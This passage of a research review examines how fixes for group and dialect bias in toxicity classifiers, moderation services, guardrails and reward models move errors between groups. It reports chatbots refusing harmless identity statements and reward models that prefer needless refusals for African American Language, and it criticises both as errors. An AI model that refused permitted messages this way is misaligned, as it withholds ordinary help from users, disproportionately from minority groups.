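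Developers can also add sentences with swapped identity terms to the training data without using a penalty in the training loss. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, this narrowed the gap on acceptable comments but left the gap on toxic ones almost unchanged. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that scores became more consistent across groups on non-toxic text but less consistent on toxic text. In one test by category, the retrained models matched the original on age but did worse on every other category, including religion, gender and sexuality.

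### Hiding dialect from the classifier

A list of words cannot remove a dialect, so *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) uses adversarial training. An encoder turns each tweet into numbers, a classifier uses them to predict abuse, and an adversary uses them to predict whether the tweet is in African American English (AAE). After ordinary training, the adversary learns to predict the dialect. The encoder and classifier then learn to detect abuse while pushing the adversary's predicted probability of AAE towards 50%, with 95% of the weight on the second goal.

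| Training dataset | AAE test tweets | False positives before | False positives after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger (100,000 tweets) | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Larger | Separate AAE sample | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Smaller (25,000 tweets) | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Smaller | Separate AAE sample | 23.7% | 24.3% |

These figures cover tweets wrongly labelled abusive or offensive. Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the smaller dataset to its labels. Annotators had marked 97% of its AAE tweets as toxic, which left only 49 acceptable ones in the test set, so a few more errors could explain the rise there. A few errors can't explain the rise in the separate sample of 20,000 tweets, where 0.7 points is about 130 tweets. The classifier may not have learned what acceptable AAE tweets look like because it had so few to learn from.

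Xia and colleagues did not report how much abuse the classifier missed in each dialect, or its false positives on non-AAE tweets. Overall accuracy fell by 0.9 points on the larger dataset, or about nine extra errors per 1,000 tweets. Since false positives on AAE tweets fell, other errors must have risen, which could be missed abuse, mistakes on tweets in other dialects, or confusion between categories such as "hateful" and "abusive".

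Hiding the dialect may not close the gap in false positives between dialects. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025), the original model's internal representation revealed a tweet's dialect with 83% accuracy. Most of the debiased versions brought this below 35%, and detection of hate speech improved slightly, but the gap barely changed. The same techniques seemed much more effective in a second set of experiments. Auditors therefore still need to measure errors in each dialect, even when an adversary fails to predict the dialect.

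### Changing the labels or the mix of data

Relabelling addresses the cause more directly. The experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that annotators who know the dialect would call fewer AAE tweets offensive. But Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on such labels, and lower ratings alone do not show whether the annotators corrected mistakes or began to excuse real abuse.

Filtering removes training examples in which the cue and the label go together. In the smaller dataset that Xia and colleagues used, it would remove most of the AAE tweets. If 97 of every 100 carry a toxic label, a developer would have to delete 94 of those 97 to split the remaining labels evenly. The three acceptable tweets would still be the only examples of harmless AAE.

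Rebalancing can narrow one gap in error rates between groups while widening another. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested a method called group balance on online comments for three attributes, including race and gender. In one model, the gap in miss rates for one attribute fell from 12.0 to 5.4, while the gap in false positive rates rose from almost zero to 1.7. For another attribute, the gap in false positive rates doubled from 5.8 to 11.5, and the gap in miss rates stayed at about 30. These figures are differences between groups, so they do not show whether any group's error rate rose.

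### Google's fairness-aware ensemble

Developers who use another company's classifier usually can't retrain it. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (Sturman, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Google, describes a small model that takes the 34 scores output by three existing classifiers and produces new scores for four kinds of harm.

The method trains this model once and measures its average score for each group, separately for acceptable and harmful text. It then draws a new training sample, choosing group i with probability proportional to e^(βLᵢ). For acceptable text, Lᵢ is the group's average score, and for harmful text it is one minus that average. If acceptable text about two groups has average scores of 0.3 and 0.1 and β is 10, the first group appears 7.4 times as often as the second in the new sample. Sampling harmful text in the same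 way should discourage the model from lowering its scores for all text about a group.

Sturman and colleagues measured how much scores varied when only the identity in a text changed. This variance fell by 66% for hate and 62% for violence. Lowering all scores also reduces variance, and halving them would cut it by 75%. That can't fully explain the drop, because a measure of precision and recall across all thresholds rose by more than 10% on the test set with swapped identities, and lowering every score in proportion would not change that measure. On the original test set, the measure fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence.

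Scores improved for some safe and some unsafe requests. The score fell from 50% to 2% for a request for advice for someone coming out as gay, and rose from 11% to 94% for a request to write a letter threatening Latinos. But Sturman and colleagues chose these examples to show successes. They did not test dialect or publish each group's miss rate before and after the fix, and they acknowledge a possible trade-off between safe and unsafe examples.

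Sturman and colleagues used a language model to screen the swapped texts for changes in meaning, reviewed the results by hand, and removed only 43 of about 16,000 prompts. Dorner's crowdworkers rejected a much larger share, though they judged different pairs, so Sturman's screening may have left some asymmetric pairs in the training data.

### Other features that replace identity

A classifier that stops using identity has to base its scores on something else. To study what that is, Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, built two training sets from comments on news articles. In one, 80% of the toxic comments and 20% of the acceptable ones concerned a particular group, such as Black people. In the other, the shares were 90% and 10%. They used invariant risk minimisation to train a classifier to rely on patterns that held equally well in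 both sets, then tested it on comments where the link between the group and toxicity was reversed.

For comments about Black people, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 48.2% to 58.1%, and the average gap in error rates fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points. But accuracy on data like the training sets fell from 85.3% to 80.6%. Adragna and colleagues also found that the classifier had come to rely on comment length. This probably makes short, acceptable comments more likely to be wrongly flagged, since Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments tend to be short.

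More equal results do not prove that a classifier has stopped using identity. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) examined a public toxicity model whose training had already reduced bias against identity words. When a sentence named certain groups, neutral and sometimes positive descriptions raised the model's scores for some kinds of toxicity.

### Detoxified language models

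Developers have also used toxicity data to stop language models from writing abuse. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of doing this on GPT-2, an early language model. One trains the model further on non-toxic text, two steer its choice of words, and one generates ten answers and keeps the least toxic. All four made its output less toxic.

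They also made the model worse at language used by minorities. Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities. With the other method, perplexity for AAE rose from about three times that for white-aligned English to almost 400 times at a strong setting. Part of the general rise probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that alone doesn't explain why perplexity rose more for minority language.

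Crowdworkers found a similar pattern when they compared continuations of 100 tweets, half of them in AAE. The detoxified models wrote less relevant and less fluent text, especially after AAE openings, and all of them tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues attribute this to toxicity datasets in which AAE and identity words are often labeled toxic.

This fix targeted toxicity rather than group bias, but it moved errors by the same mechanism. The last of the four methods is best-of-N with a toxicity classifier in place of a reward model, so the classifier's false positives on AAE became a preference for answers without AAE. Mire and colleagues later found a similar effect in reward models, which steer conversations towards White Mainstream English.

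### Recent tests of guardrails and chatbots

Many of these experiments used small networks that developers have since replaced, but newer models still make both kinds of error. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested large language models as hate speech classifiers with sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned. This is a fair test because the sentences are hateful whichever group they name. The model Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. For example, it missed "Women are just so sickening." The excess was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. No other group had a clear excess.

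Of the models tested in *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025), the guardrail Llama Guard 3 was the best at detecting toxic AI-generated text but poor at detecting stereotypes. On BBQ, a test set about social bias, its F1 score was 16.8 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B. On BEC-Pro, another such test set, Llama Guard 3 scored 0 and Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.5. Llama Guard's developers built it to detect hate and toxicity, so these results may reflect a narrower definition of harm rather than a failed bias fix.

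Chatbots can also refuse harmless messages about a group. In *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a Llama-3-8B model refused to respond to "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." The audit found that models often protected prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people.

Identity words and dialect can have opposite effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that chatbots refused more often when users said they were Black. Users who signalled their identity through dialect did not face more refusals, but they received less sanitised answers. Making responses equal across stated identities would therefore not necessarily make them equal across dialects.

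These studies don't compare models before and after a fix, so they can't show whether an earlier attempt to reduce false positives caused the models' current misses.

### Which repairs moved errors

Of the nine repairs in the table, one removed errors, three moved them and five are impossible to judge from the published results.

| Repair | Missed abuse of the same groups | Dialect | Other effects | Verdict |
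| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding acceptable examples (Dixon and colleagues) | Rates became more even | Not tested | False positive rates became more even across about 50 identity words | Removed |
| Blindness (Garg and colleagues) | Rose | Not tested | Harmless sentences about other groups scored higher | Moved |
| Counterfactual pairing with a strong penalty (Garg and colleagues) | Rose | Not tested | Little benefit for unlisted groups | Moved |
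| Invariant training (Adragna and colleagues) | Not separated from false positives | Not tested | Reliance on length, lower accuracy on the original mix | Moved |
| Adding swapped examples (Garg and colleagues, Dutch study) | Gap unchanged in one study, scores less even in the other | Not tested | Mixed by category | Unclear |
| Hiding dialect (Xia and colleagues) | Not reported by dialect | AAE false positives fell with one dataset and rose with another | Not reported | Unclear |
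| Relabelling (Sap and colleagues) | No classifier trained | Fewer offensive labels for AAE | No classifier trained | Unclear |
| Group balance (*Bridging Fairness and Explainability*) | Only gaps known | Not tested | Some gaps narrowed and others widened | Unclear |
| Google's ensemble (Sturman and colleagues) | Not reported by group | Not tested | Scores more even, small loss on the original test | Unclear |

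None of the repairs aimed at identity words was tested on dialect, so we don't know whether closing the identity gap left the dialect gap open. The one clear success was on template sentences. The strong form of pairing also looked successful on such sentences, and its extra misses appeared only in real comments.

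## What audits of moderation systems show

Researchers tried most of these repairs on classifiers they had trained themselves. Audits test the services that platforms and chatbot developers use, and they repeatedly find that these services miss abuse that contains no slurs and block harmless posts that contain sensitive words. But most audits test a service only once, after its developer has made any corrections. A single test can show that errors are uneven across groups, but usually not whether a fix moved them.

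### Implied abuse and sensitive words

Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services between March and August 2024. Their five million queries covered only about 105,000 original texts, because they sent each text to several services and also sent altered versions of many texts. The table gives results for two of their four datasets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly explicit abuse, while the posts in SBIC often imply a stereotype without stating it.

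| Service | Civil Comments: wrongly flagged | Civil Comments: missed | SBIC: wrongly flagged | SBIC: missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed a larger share of the harmful texts in SBIC. Google's service missed the fewest, but it also flagged half of the acceptable posts. It flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people from another dataset, ToxiGen. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged sentences were acceptable.

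The results on Civil Comments may overstate how well two of the services perform. Jigsaw, the Google company behind Perspective, published the dataset. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected in *Watching the Watchers*, their 2024 audit of the other four services, that Amazon had trained on it.

Hartmann and colleagues read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses to see what had gone wrong. Depending on the service, 6 to 9% of the false positives were counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech) and up to 10% were reclaimed slurs. Implied hate made up 19 to 28% of the misses. These are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a service blocks counter-speech. The researchers also disagreed with some of the datasets' labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful and 7 to 12% of each service's supposed misses to be harmless.

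Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found a similar combination on the live-streaming platform Twitch. They tested AutoMod, a tool that holds chat messages for a moderator to review. They created streams that only they could see, set the discrimination filters to maximum and had bots post more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments and wrongly flagged 16% of the acceptable ones. On two datasets of mostly implied hate, it caught only 6 to 7%.

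AutoMod seems to miss offensive messages and block acceptable ones because it relies on particular words. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages without slurs that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the group with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all of them. They also had a language model write educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive expressions. AutoMod blocked 98.5% of these, although Twitch's rules allow empowering uses when the intent is clear. Every sentence contained wording likely to trigger the filter, so this figure isn't a false positive rate for ordinary chat.

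### Which groups and services do worst

Sexual orientation stands out in several audits. Hartmann and colleagues found that replacing the majority term with "gay" in otherwise identical sentences raised scores by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested Perspective and classifiers from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, and all four had larger gaps between groups on sexual orientation than on the other attributes.

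The two audits differ on which service is fairest. Achara and Chhabra rated Google's service the fairest and OpenAI's the least fair. Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's service wrongly flagged the most and that OpenAI's results changed least when identity words were swapped.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the measures used. One of Achara and Chhabra's measures, demographic parity, compares the share of comments flagged in each group, whether or not the comments are harmful. A classifier that flags everything has no gap between groups, and one that flags at random has none on average. Achara and Chhabra found that Google's service marked the largest share of comments as unsafe, and they suggest that some of its 16 labels have little to do with safety. The service can therefore look fair by demographic parity and still block a great deal of acceptable speech.

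A group's result also depends on the test set. AutoMod's disability filter caught 44.2% of the hateful comments about disabled people in one dataset and 2.9% in another. Depending on which dataset an auditor used, they could conclude that AutoMod protects disabled people unusually well or hardly at all.

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested every group with the same sentences. The study combined 125 group names with standard insults and calls to action, added positive and neutral sentences, and ran more than 1.3 million sentences through seven systems. For identical insults, average scores for "Christians" ranged from 0.59 with Perspective to 0.97 with Mistral's moderation service. For "woke people", they ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's service to 0.94 with Mistral's.

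Some of these differences reflect policy more than error. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's gave them 0.02. For sentences that praised Black people but used a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of 0.86 to 1.00 and OpenAI's service gave 0.02 to 0.14. An auditor can't say which system is wrong without an agreed rule on whether the slur alone makes such a sentence hateful.

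Fasching and Lelkes also found that the OpenAI and Mistral services each seemed to apply one threshold to every group, about 0.40 for OpenAI and about 0.63 for Mistral. They suggest that bias may have shifted "upstream", from the thresholds into the scores. The scores do differ between groups, but Fasching and Lelkes tested each system at only one point in time, so the scores may have been uneven from the start.

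These audits mostly group texts by the people they mention, so they provide little evidence about bias against speakers. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity, such as dialect, to texts that four language models checked for hate speech. Some verdicts flipped, and the number of flips varied with the ethnicity, the kind of sign and the size of the model. The flips show inconsistency because the content had not changed, but an auditor would also need to know their direction to tell whether a group faced more wrongful blocking.

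### Flag rates for pretraining filters and guardrails

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited three guardrails and four pretraining filters. Pretraining filters remove text from web data before developers train a language model on it. The table shows the share of sentences that four of these systems flagged, by the group mentioned. The Shutterstock filter is a list of sexual vocabulary.

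| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |

These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Each guardrail called between 1.5% and 4.2% of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged unsafe. Llama Guard would therefore probably flag far fewer than 38.1% of ordinary sentences about transgender people.

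The selection may also have affected the gap. More than three-quarters of the selected sentences about transgender people contained a word from the Shutterstock list, compared with about half of those about cisgender people. The guardrails' flags tended to match that list's, so the guardrails may have been reacting partly to sexual content. This seems even more likely for mentions of Central Americans. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of those, but the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%, which suggests that many came from adult websites.

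Flag rates also include correct flags, so they can differ between groups even when error rates are equal. Suppose a guardrail wrongly flags 15% of acceptable sentences and misses 20% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If 10% of the sentences about cisgender people and 35.5% of those about transgender people were harmful, it would flag 21.5% of the first set and 38.1% of the second, matching Llama Guard's figures.

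The annotators' judgments give some reason to doubt this explanation. They would have kept 91.3% of the content the guardrails flagged, whereas in the example about three-quarters of the flagged sentences about transgender people would be harmful. But this evidence is limited. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 out of 1. Stranisci and colleagues also deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, where flags are probably wrong more often.

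The annotators also used different criteria from the guardrails. They decided whether a document should be removed, while each guardrail applied its developer's list of harms. 69% of Llama Guard's flags on sentences that had passed all the filters concerned intellectual property or privacy. Stranisci and colleagues make a good case that these systems flag too much, and that they flag mentions of transgender people and women more often. But they did not measure a false positive rate for each group, so we don't know the size of any difference in wrongful flags.

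### What a single test leaves open

Suppose an audit finds that a service wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts about gay people and misses 40% of abusive ones, and that the developer has recently tried to reduce the false positives. The audit would give the same result whether that change raised the miss rate to 40% or left it there.

| False positive rate before the fix | Miss rate before the fix | What the fix did |
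| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15% | Exchanged false positives for misses |
| 20% | 40% | Removed false positives |
| 5% | 40% | Changed neither rate |

Comparing error rates between groups doesn't show whether a fix moved errors from one group to another. If a moderation service wrongly flags 12% of acceptable posts about Muslims after a fix, the fix may have raised that rate from 5%, or the rate may already have been 12%.

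*Watching the Watchers* concludes that bias against women seems "mostly rectified", while bias against LGBTQ+ people and people of colour remains. The services it audited were more accurate for women than for most other groups, but the audit did not test any older versions, so bias against women may have been smaller to begin with. The guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues tested flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, so even the result for current versions may not apply to other systems.

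Perspective's developers corrected early versions that treated identity words as signs of abuse. Years later, in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, neutral sentences with an identity word made up 6% of Perspective's false positives, compared with 15 to 27% for the other services. On ToxiGen, where much of the hate is implied, Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of acceptable sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. It looks as if the correction reduced false positives but increased misses.

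The same audit suggests another explanation for Perspective's misses. Perspective ranked the sentences slightly better than Amazon's service did (AUC of 82.9% versus 79.2%), yet Amazon's service missed only 51.9% of the hateful ones. Many of Perspective's misses therefore probably came from a threshold that was too high for this kind of text. Perspective also defines toxicity by how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion, so a politely worded stereotype may not count as toxic. An auditor could not attribute the misses to the correction without knowing the miss rate before it.

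### Comparisons before and after a change

A few studies do compare versions or settings of the same system. They give some evidence of trade-offs between kinds of error, but none measures both error rates for each group before and after a bias fix.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) comes closest to testing whether a fix moved errors to other groups. It compares versions 1 and 5 of Perspective's toxicity model by identity term. Version 1 did badly on "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", and version 5, which followed the developers' correction, performed more evenly across terms. The test used template sentences and a single measure, pinned AUC. This measures how well the model ranks toxic sentences above non-toxic ones in a set where half the sentences are about one group and half are drawn from all groups.

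A higher pinned AUC doesn't necessarily mean fewer false flags and fewer misses. If every sentence containing "gay" scores too high, lowering all those scores by the same amount can improve how they rank against sentences about other groups. At a fixed threshold, the model would then wrongly flag fewer acceptable sentences containing "gay" but could miss more abusive ones. The comparison shows that the correction improved the ranking, but not whether misses rose.

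Later changes to Perspective affected far more text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored about 99,000 text fragments that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 fragments changed from non-toxic to toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large changes.

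Nearly all the changes went in one direction, so the effect resembles raising the threshold. It probably reduced false positives and increased misses, but the original labels were Perspective's own scores, so counting either error would require judging the texts again. Pozzobon and colleagues did not break the results down by group, and nobody will be able to rescore the fragments once Perspective closes.

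*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared an old and a new version of OpenAI's moderation service on the same texts written by language models. The old version caught 84.8% of the hateful texts with a precision of 84.4%, and the new one caught 85.4% with a precision of 82.3%. Although these totals are similar, errors could still have risen for some groups and fallen for others.

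Hartmann's two audits are not a sound basis for comparing versions. They give OpenAI's false positive rate on ToxiGen as 33.2% in the 2024 paper and 5.6% in the 2025 paper, but the papers probably contain typing errors. OpenAI's overall accuracy, at 70.3%, and the other services' figures on that dataset are almost identical in both papers. With equal numbers of hateful and acceptable sentences, neither paper's pair of error rates gives that accuracy, whereas a false positive rate of 3.3% and a miss rate of 56.0% would. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main tests after about three months and got consistent results, which shows stability over that period but not the effect of a fix.

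Shukla and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only AutoMod's filter setting. When they raised it from moderate to maximum, the share of educational and empowering sentences AutoMod blocked rose from 89.5% to 98.5%, while its overall performance improved by only 1.1%. Users who write such sentences therefore have a little more of their speech blocked, and the targets of abuse gain hardly any protection.

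Becker and colleagues offer the best evidence that a change can concentrate errors on one group. They set each detector's threshold to best balance precision and recall overall. At these thresholds, nearly all the detectors wrongly flagged many texts about gay people, such as one beginning "Gay people are awesome". Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts and 508 harmless ones. The problem disappeared with the original benchmark's results, so Becker and colleagues attribute it to their thresholds.

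This was tuning for overall performance rather than a bias fix, and the thresholds may not be the only difference between the two sets of results. Perspective's 595 flags exceed the 486 texts about each group in the new dataset, so the count must include texts from elsewhere. Still, a threshold that looks best on average can be a poor one for a particular group.

Switching to another service could also move errors between groups, and Perspective's users will soon have to switch. In Fasching and Lelkes' test, Perspective's average scores for identical insults were 0.08 higher for "Christians" than for "woke people". The gap was 0.40 with OpenAI's service and 0.03 with Mistral's. A platform that moved to OpenAI's service might protect Christians better and "woke people" worse. But the services use different scales, so the platform would have to compare miss rates at its chosen thresholds to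 be sure.

Platforms change their policies as well as their software. In 2020, Facebook reweighted hate speech according to the group it targeted. Such a change is meant to shift enforcement between groups, so a fall in removals of posts about one group would be expected. That fall counts as a rise in errors only to the extent that the posts left up still broke the rules.

Meta loosened enforcement in 2025 and published figures on mistakes and on prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking material. Overall figures like these can show a trade-off between wrongful removals and missed abuse, but not whether errors have moved from one group to another. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views go to hateful posts, five attacking group A and five attacking group B. If a policy change makes that eight and two, prevalence stays the same while members of group A face 60% more abuse. Detecting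 this would require separate figures for each targeted group, and detecting wrongful removals that fall on particular speakers would require figures by author.

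## Group bias in reward models and what corrections have done

Researchers have found group bias in reward models and reduced some of it by changing how they train the reward model or the policy. They have rarely published each group's errors before and after a correction, so it is hard to tell whether errors moved between groups. The clearest rise in errors came in an experiment that trained language models to reduce gender bias and made them worse at ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

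### Lower accuracy on African American Language

Mire and colleagues took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They used rules about grammar and pronunciation to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language (AAL), which other studies call African American English. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

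All 17 reward models ranked the AAL answers less accurately than the mainstream English ones. Accuracy fell by one to seven percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some errors rewarded a harmful reply and others a needless refusal. On the PIN question, one model scored a refusal above an answer that gave away the PIN when both were in mainstream English, but below it when both were in AAL. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model scored sympathetic advice above a flat refusal in mainstream English but below it in AAL.

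Mire and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is a shortage of AAL in preference data, which developers could fix by collecting more. But the rewriting may also cause part of the loss. AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. A test on equally awkward mainstream English would show how much of the loss comes from the dialect.

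The reward models also scored answers in mainstream English higher, whatever the user's dialect. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 scored the mainstream version of an answer above the AAL version, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 (Cohen's d, a standardised difference). When the prompt was in mainstream English, the effect sizes were similar, from 0.39 to 0.96. A policy trained against one of these models would therefore tend to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

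It is less certain that reward models penalise AAL as people actually write it. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAL tweets and their mainstream equivalents. Six models scored the mainstream texts higher, nine scored the AAL texts higher, and two showed no significant difference. Reward models usually score responses to prompts, but these texts had none, so the result doesn't settle the question.

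It is also unclear whether a correction should make reward models favour replies in AAL. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is more clearly an error, because the better of two answers should still be better when both are in AAL.

### Uneven scores and opinions

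Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested whether eight reward models gave different groups the same average score. They treated eight academic fields as occupational groups, such as physicists, economists and computer scientists, and collected 2,000 research paper titles and abstracts from each field. Each reward model scored the real abstract as a reply to a request to write one for that title.

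In every model, average scores differed significantly between fields, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. The gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring fields ranged from 10% to 263% of the model's average score.

These gaps are weak evidence of harm to any group. The benchmark assumes that abstracts are equally good in every field, and academic fields are a poor substitute for race, gender or dialect. Each abstract also answers a different prompt. A reward model that gave every economics answer two extra points would fail this test, but the extra points would cancel out in training that compares answers to the same prompt.

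The percentages also depend on where a model's scale has its zero. If two fields average 1 and 2 points, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding ten points to every score lowers that to 9% without changing any of the model's preferences. Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the top two on RewardBench had the smallest percentages. Yet one of those two, Nemotron-4-340B, had the second-largest differences by the F-statistic, which compares variation between fields with variation within them and does not depend on the zero point.

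Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models more directly with 60 demographic groups. The models scored the possible answers to survey questions, and Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared them with each group's answers. Some models matched people's opinions better than others, but they tended to match the same groups best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, all seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups.

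Elle then tried a simple correction, telling the reward model whose views to represent. Three kinds of prompt had only small effects, and most models matched a group's opinions better without them. On another stereotype test, the prompts made two models more likely to reward stereotypes and one less likely. These results suggest that giving a reward model the user's group as input may not work well for serving groups with opposite preferences, although nobody had trained these models to use that information.

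Image reward models have similar problems. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the people in an image predicted its score, in patterns that mirrored real-world demographics rather than image quality.

### A penalty on group gaps

Choi and colleagues tried to build fairness into the reward model itself. Their method, called FARO, adds a penalty on gaps between groups to the usual training loss. They trained on PRISM, a collection of preference pairs that records the age, gender, ethnicity and other attributes of the people who supplied the preferences. In simplified form, the objective is to

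minimise L + λ₂ × (|q₁ − q₂| − γ₂) + λ₃ × (|q₁ − q₃| − γ₃) + …

L is the Bradley–Terry loss, qᵢ measures how the reward model treats group i, and γᵢ is the largest gap the developer will accept. Training raises each λ while the corresponding gap exceeds this limit. Comparing every group with group 1 requires fewer penalties, but it allows groups 2 and 3 to differ by as much as γ₂ + γ₃.

Choi and colleagues offer three versions of q. They call the first demographic parity, a term that normally means flagging or approving the same share of each group. But in FARO, q is the average probability the reward model gives to the answer the person preferred. A high value means the model predicts the group's choices well, so equalising q is closer to equalising accuracy.

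Giving both groups' preferred answers the same average probability is still not the same as equal accuracy. Suppose the reward model gives group A's preferred answer a probability of 60% in every pair, so it ranks all of A's pairs correctly. For group B, it gives the preferred answer a probability of 90% in six of every ten pairs and 15% in the other four. The average is 60% for both groups, but the model ranks 40% of B's pairs wrongly.

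The penalty also permits levelling down. Suppose a reward model scores A's preferred answer two points above the alternative in every pair, and B's one point above. It then gives A's preferences a probability of 88% and B's 73%. If the model can distinguish the two groups' preferences, it could close this gap by halving A's leads. The rankings would stay the same and B would gain nothing, but a policy trained on these rewards would learn A's preferences more weakly.

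The second version is called equalised odds, which usually means equal false positive and false negative rates. Choi and colleagues instead compare the model's average probabilities between groups, separately for the pairs it ranked correctly and the pairs it ranked wrongly. A model that was right about 90% of A's pairs and 60% of B's could satisfy this definition perfectly if it was equally confident in both groups. The third version, counterfactual fairness, compares the same averages as the first but only among people who share another attribute, such as age.

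Choi and colleagues tested the method on BBQ. Each question describes people from two groups and asks, for instance, which of them committed a crime. The text contains the answer in the unambiguous version but not in the ambiguous one, where the right choice is "unknown". The bias score is positive when answers lean towards the stereotype, negative when they lean against it, and zero when they lean neither way. The table gives results for the demographic parity version of the method.

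| Model | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, unambiguous | Accuracy, ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.73 → 6.81 | −0.811 → −1.010 | 63.9% → 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 → 9.15 | 1.42 → 1.01 | 42.1% → 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 → 9.11 | −0.092 → −0.104 | 59.0% → 59.2% |

Gemma's bias on ambiguous questions fell by 7.9 points, more than half, while its bias on unambiguous ones moved 0.2 points further from zero, so hardly any of the bias can have moved from one kind of question to the other. On unambiguous questions, all three models shifted slightly against stereotypes under all three versions of the penalty, which took Gemma and Qwen further from zero and brought Phi closer.

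Choi and colleagues give no results for individual groups or attributes, either with their main findings or in the appendix, so bias could have fallen for some groups and risen for others. For example, if bias fell by 12 points on questions about race and rose by 4 on an equal number of questions about disability, the average would still improve by 4 points.

The comparison also lacks a suitable control, because Choi and colleagues compared FARO reward models with the original language models and not with reward models trained on PRISM without the penalty. Training on PRISM alone might have reduced the bias. BBQ also measures stereotypes about the people in a text, while the penalty equalises how well the model predicts the choices of the people who supplied the preferences, so a reward model could improve on one without improving on the other.

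In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use "fairness" to mean an even spread of reward across types of data, such as answer pairs about helpfulness and those about harmlessness. Their method encourages a similar reward margin between the preferred and rejected answers in every pair. One of their measures of evenness, Jain's index, is 1 when all margins are equal and 0.8 for margins of 3 and 1.

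Equal margins aren't always right, though. If people choose one answer 95% of the time in one pair and 60% of the time in another, the correct Bradley–Terry margins are about 2.9 and 0.4 points. Moving these margins closer together would make the model's probabilities less accurate.

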